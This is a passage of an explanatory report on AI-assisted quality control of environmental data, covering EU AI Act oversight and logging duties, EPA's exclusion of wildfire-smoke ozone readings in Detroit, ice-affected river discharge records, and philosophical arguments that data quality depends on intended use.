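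The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it does not cover a university model that cleans river data for a climate study. A commercial tool doing the same job might not count as solely for research, but it would still not be a safety component of a water supply. Either system's legal status could change if a waterworks later used it in its operations.

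A model that suggests corrections to the river levels in a national agency's flood forecasts is probably not high-risk under the Act, because Annex III is an exhaustive list and does not mention flood forecasting. The model might well count as a safety component, since a wrong correction could delay a warning and lead to deaths, and it could do more harm than some systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

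Other uses of the same model could bring it under the rules. The Commission's draft classifies a system as high-risk if it links real-time water levels to the management of locks for road traffic, for instance when there is a risk of flooding. If the correction model were part of that system, the Commission would assess the two together. Annex III also covers AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. A model that corrects river levels is at least two steps from that decision, and it is unclear whether the category extends that far. Another entry covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. That entry might apply if investigators used a model to decide whether a polluter's discharge sensor had been working.

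The treatment plant is the clearest candidate for high-risk status. A model there might clean the turbidity readings and use them to set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes particles clump together so that filters can remove them. If turbidity really rises from 0.5 to 17 NTU and the model classifies the rise as a sensor fault, the plant will keep dosing for clear water. The model would very probably be high-risk if the government has identified the drinking-water plant as critical and the plant has no independent safeguard. None of the exceptions would fit, because the model's output directly changes the treatment. The Commission applies the same rules to sewage works, although "supply of water" does not obviously include them.

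A provider could still argue that the controller is a normal part of the plant rather than a safety component. A recital to the Act describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and a plant may need its dosing controller. The Commission's draft is inconsistent on this point. It counts a bridge-monitoring system as an additional safety component because operators can manage the bridge without it, but excludes a traffic analysis system partly because traffic systems can function without it. The Omnibus wording on dangerous failures weakens the provider's argument. The provider would have a better case for classifying the controller as lower-risk if an independent turbidity meter automatically closed the outlet.

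Under Article 25, the waterworks also becomes the provider if it connects a correction tool sold for ordinary record-keeping to the dosing pumps in a way that makes the tool high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the tool was not to be changed into a high-risk system. A buyer therefore has reason to look for that clause first.

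### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article lists five abilities that the overseer should have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An interface with only an "accept" button would give the operator little help with any of them. The last column of the table shows one way to comply, since the Act does not prescribe particular screens or tests.

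| The overseer must be able to | With only an "accept" button | A design more likely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The operator sees 0.5 NTU but not how the model performs in storms | Test results for storms and maintenance; an alert when corrections become more frequent |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Accepting is the easiest action | Training, planted errors, and the raw reading shown first |
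| Interpret the output correctly | The operator sees a value without its uncertainty or the evidence for it | Uncertainty, nearby sensors and the maintenance log beside the value |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can ignore a suggestion but not undo an earlier correction | Options to reject, hold or undo, with the raw data intact |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The model keeps running whatever the operator does | A switch to manual control with a safe preset dose |

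Stopping the controller safely takes particular care at a treatment plant, because simply shutting it down might also stop the coagulant while water keeps flowing through the filters. A safe state might be a fixed coagulant dose high enough for cloudy water, or an intake that stays closed until an operator takes over.

Article 14 allows the operator to monitor the controller and intervene without having to approve every output. A controller that adjusted the dose every five minutes would make 288 decisions a day, and an operator who had to approve them all would soon stop checking. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, so a waterworks does not need an equivalent of the second hydrographer who approves USGS records.

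### Logs and the deployer's duties

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in practice. A list of accepted suggestions would probably not be enough, since it would omit events such as a model update or an hour when the controller ran on data from a failed sensor.

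A log could comply with the article and still lack much of what an auditor needs to reconstruct a value. For water systems, the article does not expressly require a log to include the raw reading, the reviewer's name or the reason for a decision. The requirement to record the names of the people who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for environmental records; USGS audits, for example, can come up to 15 months later. A European agency with a similar schedule could meet the minimum and still delete the logs before anyone audited the data. Keeping them for three years, as EPA requires for emissions records, would be safer.

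Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An "accept" button does not give an operator any of these. If an operator needs a manager's permission to reject a dose, the manager has the authority and may also need the training.

The deployer must also ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. At a treatment plant, this could make sensor maintenance part of compliance with the AI Act. A waterworks that let its turbidity meter foul for months might breach the duty even if the model worked as designed.

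The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

### The position in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some radio equipment. The lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Omnibus did not amend the articles on oversight, logs or deployers' duties described here.

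An Annex III system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. This applies to each type and model, so a supplier can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new river data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged, but a private water company could keep using an unchanged system after that without meeting the rules.

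The Commission accepted comments on its draft guidelines until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It appears not to have published one by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

Technical standards are also late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development, including any on how to meet the duties on oversight and logs.

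### Whether required oversight may be nominal

A company could comply with many of these duties without making the system safer. Article 14 requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require proof that they catch errors. The online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures missed most errors of meaning. A waterworks could train its staff and give them a stop button, and they could still miss a similar share.

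IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a concern that people are not always good judges of AI decisions, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. The law may also make it easier to blame an operator for accepting a bad value than to blame the provider for a design that made the error hard to see.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not rely on overseers alone. Providers must also manage risks and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and deployers must give overseers real authority. Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in the IAPP article that organisations draw on their experience with the EU's data protection law, which also has rules on human intervention.

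In its draft, the Commission also gives some idea of what it considers a genuine review. Under the exception for past decisions, the reviewer must consider the software's result together with the evidence behind the original human assessment. If regulators applied the same standard to Article 14, an operator who clicked "accept" without looking at the raw turbidity readings would not meet it.

That would give regulators grounds to act against nominal oversight, but they could rarely detect it from logs alone. A future standard on oversight could require deployers to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch and to make the results available to inspectors.

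## Wildfire smoke: accurate readings left out of decisions

When regulators decide whether a city's air meets a national standard, they can exclude accurate readings taken during a wildfire if the readings meet the conditions in EPA's exceptional events rule (40 CFR 50.14). The treatment of a reading can therefore depend on its use, much as the same software can be high-risk under the AI Act in one use and not in another. Unlike Part 75, which fills gaps in a power plant's data with substitute values, the rule excludes valid readings without replacing them.

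### What a state has to show

Congress created the exception in 2005, and EPA last revised its regulations comprehensively in *Treatment of Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* (2016). An exceptional event must affect air quality and be impossible to control or prevent by reasonable means. It must also be either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur in the same place. Hot weather, stagnant air and a polluter's breach of the rules do not qualify.

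The state has to notify EPA, flag the affected readings and submit a "demonstration". Judge Helene White, in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2025), lists what it must contain:

- an account of the event and how its emissions led to the high reading at that monitor
- evidence of a "clear causal relationship" between the two
- a comparison with readings from the same monitor at other times
- evidence that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented the event
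- evidence that the event was natural or unlikely to recur.

The state takes public comments on its draft demonstration before sending it to EPA. If EPA agrees with the demonstration, it also takes comments before making the exclusion final. A state that proves its case is entitled to the exclusion. EPA can refuse, as it did when Illinois blamed fires in Arizona for high ozone near Chicago in June 2020.

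An excluded reading stays in EPA's national database, the Air Quality System. The exclusion applies only to a list of regulatory decisions (EPA, 2019), so other users can still use the reading. EPA considers a request to exclude a reading only if it has "regulatory significance", meaning that the exclusion would affect one of those decisions. Many smoky days therefore never go through the process.

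### How two days changed Detroit's result

Ground-level ozone irritates the lungs and worsens asthma. It forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, which come from vehicles, factories and fires. The national standard is 70 parts per billion (ppb).

To test an area against the standard, EPA calculates a "design value" for each monitor. It finds the highest eight-hour average on each day, takes the fourth-highest of these daily values in each year, and averages the results over three years. It then drops any decimals, so 70.9 counts as 70. The area meets the standard if every monitor's design value is 70 or less.

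On 24 and 25 June 2022, ozone exceeded 70 ppb at the East 7 Mile monitor in Detroit. The Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE) blamed smoke from Canadian wildfires and asked EPA to exclude both days. EPA proposed to accept this request in *Air Plan Approval; Michigan; Clean Data Determination for the Detroit Area* (2023), which gives the values without those days. The environmental group Sierra Club (2024) gives the design value with both days included in its court brief, citing EPA's records.

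| East 7 Mile, fourth-highest day (ppb) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Design value | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the smoke days | 73 | 69 | 71 to 73 | 71 | No |
| Without the smoke days | 73 | 69 | 67 | 69 | Yes |

The brief does not state the 2022 value with the smoke days included, but it must have been from 71 to 73 to give a design value of 71. Leaving out the two days made the sixth-highest day of the year the fourth-highest. All the other monitors in the seven-county area met the standard, although Allen Park was exactly at 70. The result for the whole area therefore depended on two days at one monitor. The exclusion could also affect the design values for 2021–2023 and 2022–2024, which include 2022.

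### The evidence that smoke was to blame

The fires were in Saskatchewan and Manitoba, about 1,430 miles away. EPA's final rule of the same name (May 2023) relied on smoke maps, weather data and models of the path the air had taken. A monitor in nearby Dearborn had also recorded a spike in brown carbon, a product of incomplete burning, after a cold front on 23 June, even though pollution normally falls after one passes.

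EGLE had also compared the two days with earlier days of similar weather. Ozone on the earlier days never exceeded 61 ppb, which suggested that local pollution alone would not have pushed ozone above the limit.

Sierra Club replied that fine particles and carbon monoxide, the usual signs of smoke, were not especially high at East 7 Mile. The brown carbon had peaked the day before the first high ozone reading. EGLE had also dropped several days from its weather comparison because they might have been smoky, but it submitted no evidence that they were. EPA answered that a state does not have to prove smoke on comparison days as rigorously as on the days it wants to exclude.

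That answer leaves a weakness in the comparison. If the dropped days had high ozone and little smoke, leaving them out would make Detroit's ordinary pollution look lower than it was. The other evidence makes it likely that smoke reached the city, but it is less useful for estimating how much ozone the smoke added.

### The court ruling and Detroit's status since

In May 2023 EPA accepted the exclusion and changed Detroit's official status from "nonattainment" to "attainment". Nonattainment areas face stricter pollution controls. Michigan had issued new rules for sources such as vehicle-coating operations that April, but it suspended their enforcement in the Detroit area after the change, according to Sierra Club's brief.

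Sierra Club sued over EPA's exclusion of high smog readings in Detroit. *Court backs EPA's use of compliance waiver for Detroit smog* (E&E News, 2025) calls the suit a rare legal challenge to an exclusion. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion but cancelled Detroit's change of status. The judges asked whether EPA had considered the evidence and explained its decision reasonably, and courts defer to agencies most on scientific questions. The ruling therefore establishes that EPA could reasonably conclude that smoke caused the high readings, but not that smoke did cause them.

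The change of status failed instead because Michigan had not submitted a required plan for industrial pollution controls. EPA argued that this did not matter because the plan was due after Michigan applied for the change. The court held that a state must meet every requirement that applies when EPA makes the change.

EPA restored Detroit's nonattainment status for the 2015 ozone standard in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 29 June. In November it found from 2021–2023 data that the area had nevertheless met the standard by its August 2024 deadline. The finding excludes data from two days at Allen Park and four at East 7 Mile in the summer of 2023, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026).

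Commenters objected that local sources produced most of the ozone and that Michigan had waited two and a half years to submit its evidence. EPA replied that Michigan had filed less than three months after the court ruling. But the state had published a draft for comment by October 2025, according to Planet Detroit (2025), so it had begun the work before the ruling.

EPA is also trying again to change Detroit's status. Its proposal *Air Plan Approval; Michigan; Redesignation of the Detroit, MI Area to Attainment* (2026), signed in July, would exclude smoke days at two more monitors, including one day in 2025. Even with those days excluded, the Oak Park monitor's values for 2023 to 2025 are 73, 69 and 69, and their average of 70.3 passes only because EPA drops the decimal.

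The proposal would also move the deadline for Michigan's missing plan to 5 December 2026. If EPA changed the area's status before then, the plan would not yet be due. EPA would then comply with the wording of the court's ruling, but Michigan would still avoid the requirement that decided the case.

In May 2026, EPA found that Cleveland met the ozone standard for 2023–2025, relying on an exceptional events request as it had for Detroit (EPA, 2026).

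Exclusions may soon matter more for fine particles, a major component of smoke. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused EPA's request to cancel a stricter particle standard set in 2024 (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*, 2026). A July ruling gave EPA until early 2027 to identify the areas that violate the standard (Silva, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, 2026). In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the decision that upheld the standard (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule*, 2026). If the standard survives, states near the limit will have a strong reason to request exclusions for smoke.

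### Three uses of the same reading

A person with asthma needs to know about high ozone while it is happening, whatever its source. EPA agreed to exclude the June 2022 readings seven months after the monitor took them, and the 2023 readings more than two and a half years after. A warning system can't wait for that decision, and the decision wouldn't change the advice.

A researcher studying asthma also needs the smoky days. Suppose ozone is 50 ppb on eight days and 80 ppb on two smoky ones. The average exposure is 56 ppb, but it falls to 50 ppb if the study uses the regulatory data, which exclude the smoky days. The study would also lose the two days most likely to show whether high ozone sends more people to hospital.

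| Use | When it needs the reading | Treatment of a smoky day | Harm if software deletes the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health warning | Within hours | Use it | People go outside without knowing the risk |
| Compliance decision | Months or years later | Leave it out if EPA agrees | Nobody can check the state's case |
| Exposure study | Often years later | Keep it | The study underestimates what people breathed |

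A single "good" or "bad" label would fail at least one of these users. The warning would fail if software ignored the reading because it was labeled "bad", and EPA could not apply the exclusion if a "good" label meant that every user should count the reading. The database needs separate fields for whether the monitor worked properly, whether smoke was present, and which decisions the reading is excluded from. The last field should also give the date and reason for each exclusion, because one day can count in several design values.

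AI quality control could replace an accurate reading before anyone makes these distinctions. According to EPA's final rule, ozone at East 7 Mile had risen by 30 ppb or more from one day to the next only five times in five years, including on 24 June 2022. A model trained on the monitor's normal readings might well flag such a jump as a fault. If it also replaced the reading automatically, residents might get no warning, and EGLE would have no high reading to explain.

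### Whether exclusion hides pollution

States argue that they should not have to impose new controls because of fires they can't prevent. A Michigan factory could install expensive equipment and the smoke would still arrive from Manitoba. In *Southeast Michigan Ozone Exceptional Event Demonstration open for public comment*, EGLE describes excluding smoke days as a way to focus regulation on "actions that will improve air quality." Its spokesperson told Planet Detroit (2023) that the data without the smoke days accurately reflect the improvements regulation in Michigan can influence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups also urged the court to uphold EPA's use of the rule.

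Health advocates reply that people's lungs react to the total amount of ozone. The Sierra Club argues in its brief that excluding readings lets states "pretend air pollution in a community is lower than it actually is". According to Planet Detroit (2025), the East 7 Mile monitor is in a community with some of Michigan's highest asthma hospitalization rates and had recorded ozone above the federal standard for a decade.

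Both sides have a point, partly because officials use the design value for two purposes. One is to decide whether a state must do more, and leaving out distant smoke is reasonable for that purpose. But officials also use it to tell residents that their air meets a health standard, as EPA did when its final rule answered concerns about asthma by noting that ozone levels "now meet health-based air quality standards". But with the smoke days included, the design value at East 7 Mile was still above the standard.

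EPA could reduce this problem by publishing both design values side by side. Residents would see 71 with smoke and 69 without, and the state would still benefit from the exclusion. Joe Farman's suggestion for the Antarctic data, to report how much the software had set aside, would work here too.

The states' argument also weakens if local pollution adds to the ozone on smoky days. Michigan can't stop the fires, but it can still cut emissions from Detroit's traffic and factories, and those cuts might matter more than usual on a smoky day. Frequent fires raise another difficulty, because the law requires an event to be unlikely to recur only if human activity caused it. A state could therefore exclude readings from smoky days every summer, even if smoke became a normal part of the season.

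### What AI could estimate

A machine-learning model could provide a better baseline than a handful of comparison days. Developers would train it on weather, traffic and ozone data from days without smoke, then use it to predict what ozone would have been on a smoky day without the fire. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives an estimate of the smoke's contribution.

Suppose the monitor measures 78 ppb and the model predicts 66 without smoke, with a standard error of 5. Smoke probably added about 12 ppb. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ozone had about a one in six chance of reaching 71 without smoke. The rule does not specify how small that chance must be for the causal relationship to be "clear", so EPA has to decide.

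Now suppose the model predicts 72 without smoke. The fire made the air worse, but the day would probably have broken the limit anyway. Subtracting the smoke would leave 72 on the record, while excluding the day would also remove the local pollution from it. Improving the model's accuracy wouldn't settle which approach is fairer. In Detroit, EPA excluded the smoke days, and adjusting them instead would be a change of policy.

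EPA's approved exclusions would be poor training labels for smoke, because states request an exclusion only when it might change a decision. A model trained on them would learn to classify smoky days in cities well below the limit as normal. Developers would need independent evidence of smoke, such as satellite images and brown carbon measurements. They would also need to define a smoke-free day before looking at the ozone readings, to avoid the weakness in EGLE's comparison.

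A state could also try several models and submit the one that gave the highest estimate of smoke's contribution to ozone. EPA could prevent this by running one published model for every state and every high-ozone day, including days no state has asked to exclude. Residents' groups could then use the same estimates to challenge a state's request. Commenters on the Detroit case complained that affected communities may lack the technical expertise to find evidence against a state's claim.

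## River ice: does data quality depend on intended use?

EPA can leave an accurate ozone reading out of one decision and keep it for others. River ice raises a similar problem in winter because it can make a discharge figure wrong even when the stage reading used to calculate it is right. In the first version of the HydroGEM paper (2025), Ul Haq and colleagues argued that decisions about data quality involve value judgements about how people will use the data, how much uncertainty is acceptable and what constraints apply. If so, a model that has learned only the patterns in the readings can't determine which readings to keep.

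### What ice does to a gauge

Ice slows the water, so the river needs a larger cross-section to carry the same flow, and its surface rises. A rating curve made for open water converts that higher level into an overestimate of the flow.

The invented gauge's original curve is Q = 40(H − 1)^1.5. In December the river carries 135 cubic feet per second, which would produce a stage of 3.25 feet in open water. Ice raises the surface by 1.75 feet, so the sensor correctly reads 5.00 feet. At that stage the curve gives 320 cubic feet per second, more than twice the true flow.

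The problem is common. In a 1987 survey for USGS's *Evaluation of Selected Methods for Determining Streamflow During Periods of Ice Effect*, field offices reported ice effects at 3,734 of 6,616 gauges. USGS describes three typical situations:

| Situation | Stage reading | Discharge from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ice freezes the sensor or blocks its beam | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ice builds up on the rock or weir that controls the water level | Right | Wrong, usually too high |
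| Water freezes along the banks upstream, but the control stays mostly clear | Right | Lower, and roughly right |

The third situation, a real drop in flow as ice forms, is easy to mistake for a fault. According to YukonU Research Centre's *Improving Winter Discharge Estimates* (2022), a draft report funded by the Canadian government, ice formation can cut a river's flow by 10 per cent or, in small Arctic streams, stop it. People in Alaska once blamed the missing water on somebody upstream in Yukon storing it in hydroelectric reservoirs.

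### How the two countries correct winter records

According to Ul Haq and colleagues, USGS typically makes moderate adjustments that keep stage and discharge in their usual relation, while Canadian staff often keep the high stage and cut the discharge substantially. At the invented gauge, the Canadian approach would leave the stage at 5.00 feet and change the discharge from 320 to 135.

Ul Haq and colleagues' description of American practice doesn't match USGS's public guidance, and they cite no USGS document for it. USGS explains that when ice builds up on the control, the higher stage is real but the discharge computed from it is wrong. Staff typically remove the discharge from the online data, then estimate the flow by other means, including measurements through holes in the ice. The procedure in a 1983 USGS manual was likewise to correct for ice in a later update of the computed record.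 For Canadian practice, Ul Haq and colleagues cite Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Ice Conditions Warning*, a public notice that doesn't explain how staff make corrections.

Both agencies therefore seem to accept the stage and re-estimate the discharge. They differ more clearly in how they treat live data. Environment and Climate Change Canada keeps showing the discharge from the open-water curve, warns that it is invalid, and leaves users to judge whether it is reasonable for "their immediate purpose". USGS usually removes the figure. That protects a user who would accept 320 as correct, but an expert who knew how to adjust the figure loses a useful starting point.

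### Why the model's suggestions diverged

At one Canadian station, HydroGEM flagged mostly the same hours for correction as staff did, with an F1 of 0.859. But for an icy period in March, staff cut the discharge sharply and left the stage high, while the model's suggested values followed the relation between stage and discharge that it had learned from American data. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that the model had learned American correction practice.

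Their data preparation suggests another explanation. They fitted a rating curve at each training gauge and dropped every window that contained a stage-discharge pair far from the curve, such as a stage of 5.00 feet with a discharge of 135. This screening probably removed many correctly approved winter records, so few training examples showed a high stage with a low flow as normal.

The American test had a related weakness. To imitate ice, Ul Haq and colleagues raised the stage by 15 to 55 per cent and lowered the discharge by up to 10 per cent. At the invented gauge, this could raise the stage from 3.25 to 5.00 feet while leaving the discharge at about 135, as in a correct winter record. In a raw record, however, software has calculated the discharge from the stage, so both values are too high for the actual flow but still fall exactly on the curve. HydroGEM's score on artificial ice is therefore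 weak evidence of whether it can find ice in raw data.

A model that adjusts data to fit the usual relation between stage and flow might also suggest lowering the stage to 3.25 feet. If a reviewer accepted this change, the record would lose a real rise of 1.75 feet. An emergency manager watching an ice jam needs the original reading, even if little water is flowing under the ice.

### Shifts and overrides in Canadian records

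Gharari, Whitfield and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the provenance of information across Canadian hydrometric stations*, examined how the Water Survey of Canada, the government's river-gauging service, produces its discharge figures. They describe two main ways of departing from a rating curve. A temporary shift moves the curve along the stage axis, and an override replaces the discharge value directly.

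Suppose a hydrographer drills through the ice at the invented gauge on 29 December and measures 135 at a stage of 5.00 feet. A shift of −1.75 feet makes the curve agree:

40 × (5.00 − 1.75 − 1)^1.5 = 135

The software then changes the shift steadily between the dates the hydrographer enters. If the ice began to form on 1 December, the shift on 17 December is −1.00 foot, and a stage of 4.25 feet that day gives 135. If the ice didn't form until 20 December, there is no shift on the 17th and the same stage gives 234. The hydrographer has to choose the date from evidence such as air temperatures and photographs.

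With an override, staff might draw a line between two measurements, use readings from a neighbouring gauge or estimate a flood peak with a hydraulic model. Gharari and colleagues tried to recalculate the published discharge at about 1,340 year-round stations from the stage, the curves and the shifts. Their results were within 5 per cent of the agency's figures 69 per cent of the time, and they attribute most of the larger differences to overrides.

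That 31 per cent is not arbitrary. The agency's staff can read one another's comments as well as the downloadable data the researchers used, and a colleague checks that the estimates are repeatable before approval. But outsiders can't reproduce these figures, and Gharari and colleagues recommend storing the reason for the size and date of each shift or override.

Gharari and colleagues also found large regional differences. At some stations run from Calgary, staff apply a temporary shift on more than 300 days a year, whereas offices in eastern and western Canada more often use overrides. They add that USGS also uses both methods, which further weakens the contrast between the two countries.

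These practices affect how to read HydroGEM's Canadian test, which treated staff corrections as faults. Many of the corrected hours may have come from sensors that were working under ice or weeds, which could partly explain why so many hours were corrected even in summer.

### Disagreement about facts

Experts often disagree about winter flows. YukonU Research Centre describes a 2019 experiment, led by Dahl, in which 17 technologists estimated ice-affected discharge from the same data with the same tools. Their estimates all differed, some significantly.

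The technologists were all trying to estimate how much water was in the river. That question had a true answer, which a measurement through the ice could have supplied. They disagreed because they lacked evidence and had different experience, not because they cared about different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that data quality depends on values.

Hydrographers' judgement may still be the best available method. In the winter of 1987–88, USGS measured the flow at three Iowa gauges every one to five days to establish a reference record. It then compared 17 estimation methods, giving each only the data that a normal six-week visit schedule would provide. The two best methods that relied on a hydrographer's judgement were about as accurate as the best method that did not.

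Machine learning may now do better. Zeynoddin, Ghobrial and colleagues (2026), in *An Innovative Data-Driven Framework for Continuous Estimation of Ice-Affected Discharge*, predict the ratio of the true discharge to the open-water curve's estimate. At the invented gauge, this ratio is 135 ÷ 320, or 0.42. They trained a separate model for each of six Canadian stations, using river and weather data. On test data, the correlation was about 0.90, compared with an average of 0.16 for a simple smoothing method. A single design for all stations was less reliable. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since estimates that were always twice the true ratio would have a correlation of 1.

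Better models could therefore remove much of the disagreement without anyone discussing values, but somebody still has to decide how good an estimate must be, and that decision depends on values. YukonU Research Centre notes that some users are content to assume that flow declines steadily all winter, but that the resulting errors can be unacceptable to hydroelectric producers, flood forecasters and biologists. If an agency sends a crew to drill more holes in the ice for the users who need better estimates, it has less money for other gauges.

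### The argument in five premises

In March 2026 Ul Haq and colleagues dropped the passage on value judgements, but they still wrote that the right correction depends on the operating context, how people will use the data and each agency's procedures. The fuller argument can be set out like this:

1. The evidence rarely makes it certain whether a reading is right.
2. Anyone who keeps, removes or corrects a reading must therefore decide how much evidence is enough.
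3. How much is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be depends on what people use the data for.
5. The readings themselves contain no information about those uses or the harm a mistake would do.

It follows that no amount of pattern recognition in the readings alone can settle which ones to keep.

The first three premises come from the philosopher Richard Rudner's paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner pointed out that we would demand much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they accept a hypothesis, so in Rudner's view value judgements are part of their work as scientists.

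Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the point from final conclusions to earlier steps, including how scientists classify their data. One of Douglas's examples is a set of liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists will tend to overstate the danger if they call every borderline slide a tumour, and understate it if they call none a tumour. A hydrographer who has to flag or pass a borderline reading is in much the same position.

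The fourth premise has support from research on data quality. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Richard Wang and Diane Strong (1996) surveyed people who used data at work and defined high-quality data as data fit for those people to use. They classed timeliness and completeness as dependent on the task, but accuracy as an intrinsic quality. Their work therefore supports a moderate version of the argument, in which the intended use determines whether an error of 0.1 foot matters but not whether 5.00 feet is the true stage.

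In *Data Models, Representation and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker (2021) similarly hold that data do represent the world, but that people should judge them by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose, given the user, the method and the circumstances. Gharari and colleagues also urge users of Canadian discharge data to ask whether the data are fit for their intended use.

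### From costs to a threshold

A short calculation makes the third and fourth premises precise. Let p be the probability that a reading is false. Let C_remove be the cost of removing a true reading, and C_keep the cost of keeping a false one. Removing the reading is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_remove. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost is p × C_keep. Removal is the cheaper choice when

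p > C_remove ÷ (C_remove + C_keep)

Suppose a model gives a sudden high reading a 30 per cent chance of being false. For a flood warning, removing a true reading could leave people in danger, while keeping a false one might cost the forecaster a few phone calls. In a study of trends over 50 years, one missing hour hardly matters, but a false peak could distort a whole year's maximum. With illustrative costs, the results are:

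| | Flood warning | Trend study |
|---|---|---|
| C_remove | 100 | 1 |
| C_keep | 5 | 4 |
| Threshold for removal | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost of removing | 70 | 0.7 |
| Expected cost of keeping | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Decision at p = 0.3 | Keep | Remove |

The two users agree completely about the evidence, and each is right to treat the reading differently.

Nobody can measure these costs exactly, but only their ratio matters, and a rough estimate is often enough. At p = 0.3, the decision changes when C_keep is about 2.3 times C_remove. In the flood example, C_keep is only a twentieth of C_remove, so the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about 47 to change the decision. In the trend study, an error by a factor of only 1.7 would change it.

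Naming the intended use may not be enough to set the costs. The figure of 5 assumes a forecaster will check a false reading before acting on it. If the reading automatically triggered an evacuation, the cost of keeping a false one might be 300. The threshold would then fall to 0.25, and the rule would remove the same reading.

### Leaving the decision to users

Three years after Rudner's paper, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. One finding may serve many purposes, so how much harm an error does depends on the use.

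This suits sensor data well because an agency would not have to choose which user to serve. It could publish the raw reading with a fault probability of 0.3, and the forecaster would keep the reading while the trend researcher dropped it.

The same approach works for corrections, where users need a range as well as a best estimate. Suppose a hydrographer estimates the flow under the ice at 135 cubic feet per second, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. A town that plans to take water from the river might lose four times as much from each unit of overestimate as from each unit of underestimate. Its best planning figure is then 118, which the true flow has a 20 per cent chance of falling below. A user for whom underestimates were four times as harmful would plan for 152. If the agency published only the 118, it would mislead other users. It should publish 135 with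 the uncertainty, so that each user can calculate their own planning figure.

Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 must still decide that the evidence for that number is good enough. This is a difficulty for HydroGEM's untested probabilities, but it is less serious than Rudner's original problem, because an agency can test probabilities against later measurements and publish the result without knowing what each user stands to lose.

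Douglas's point about classification is harder to answer, because someone has to define a fault before a model can estimate its probability. At 5.00 feet under ice, the sensor is working but the discharge is wrong. A model trained to find broken sensors should give this hour a low fault probability, while one trained on Canadian corrections should give it a high one, and both could be accurate. The agency would have to publish separate probabilities for stage and discharge and explain what each one covers, and those choices depend on what it expects users to need.

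Many users also can't make the decision themselves. Most requests for USGS data come from software, and a program built to read a single number will probably ignore a probability. The agency then makes the decision for those users when it chooses what to supply by default. Jeffrey's reply reduces the number of value judgements an agency has to make, but the agency must still choose definitions and defaults.

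### Faults that spoil the data for every use

Some readings seem bad for any purpose. If a float freezes in place and reports 5.00 feet for a month, neither the forecaster nor the trend researcher can use those readings to measure the river. One might therefore object that data quality is a matter of fact rather than intended use.

The threshold rule explains why such cases seem to involve no value judgments. If p is 0.999, removal is the better choice unless removing a true reading would do more than 999 times as much harm as keeping a false one. Hardly any use of the data makes the harms that unequal, so nearly everyone reaches the same decision, even if they weigh the harms differently.

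The intended use therefore matters most for readings with an intermediate probability of being faulty and for those, such as stage under ice, that are right for one quantity but misleading for another. Software can safely handle obvious faults almost regardless of how serious each kind of error would be, provided that the probability of a fault is close to 1. People can misjudge that probability, as NASA's team did when it considered ozone readings below 180 units very doubtful.

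A frozen float's record is useless as a measurement of the river, but if the agency has kept it, a technician can use it to see when the float stuck and whether it also sticks on milder nights.

### Algorithms that use costs

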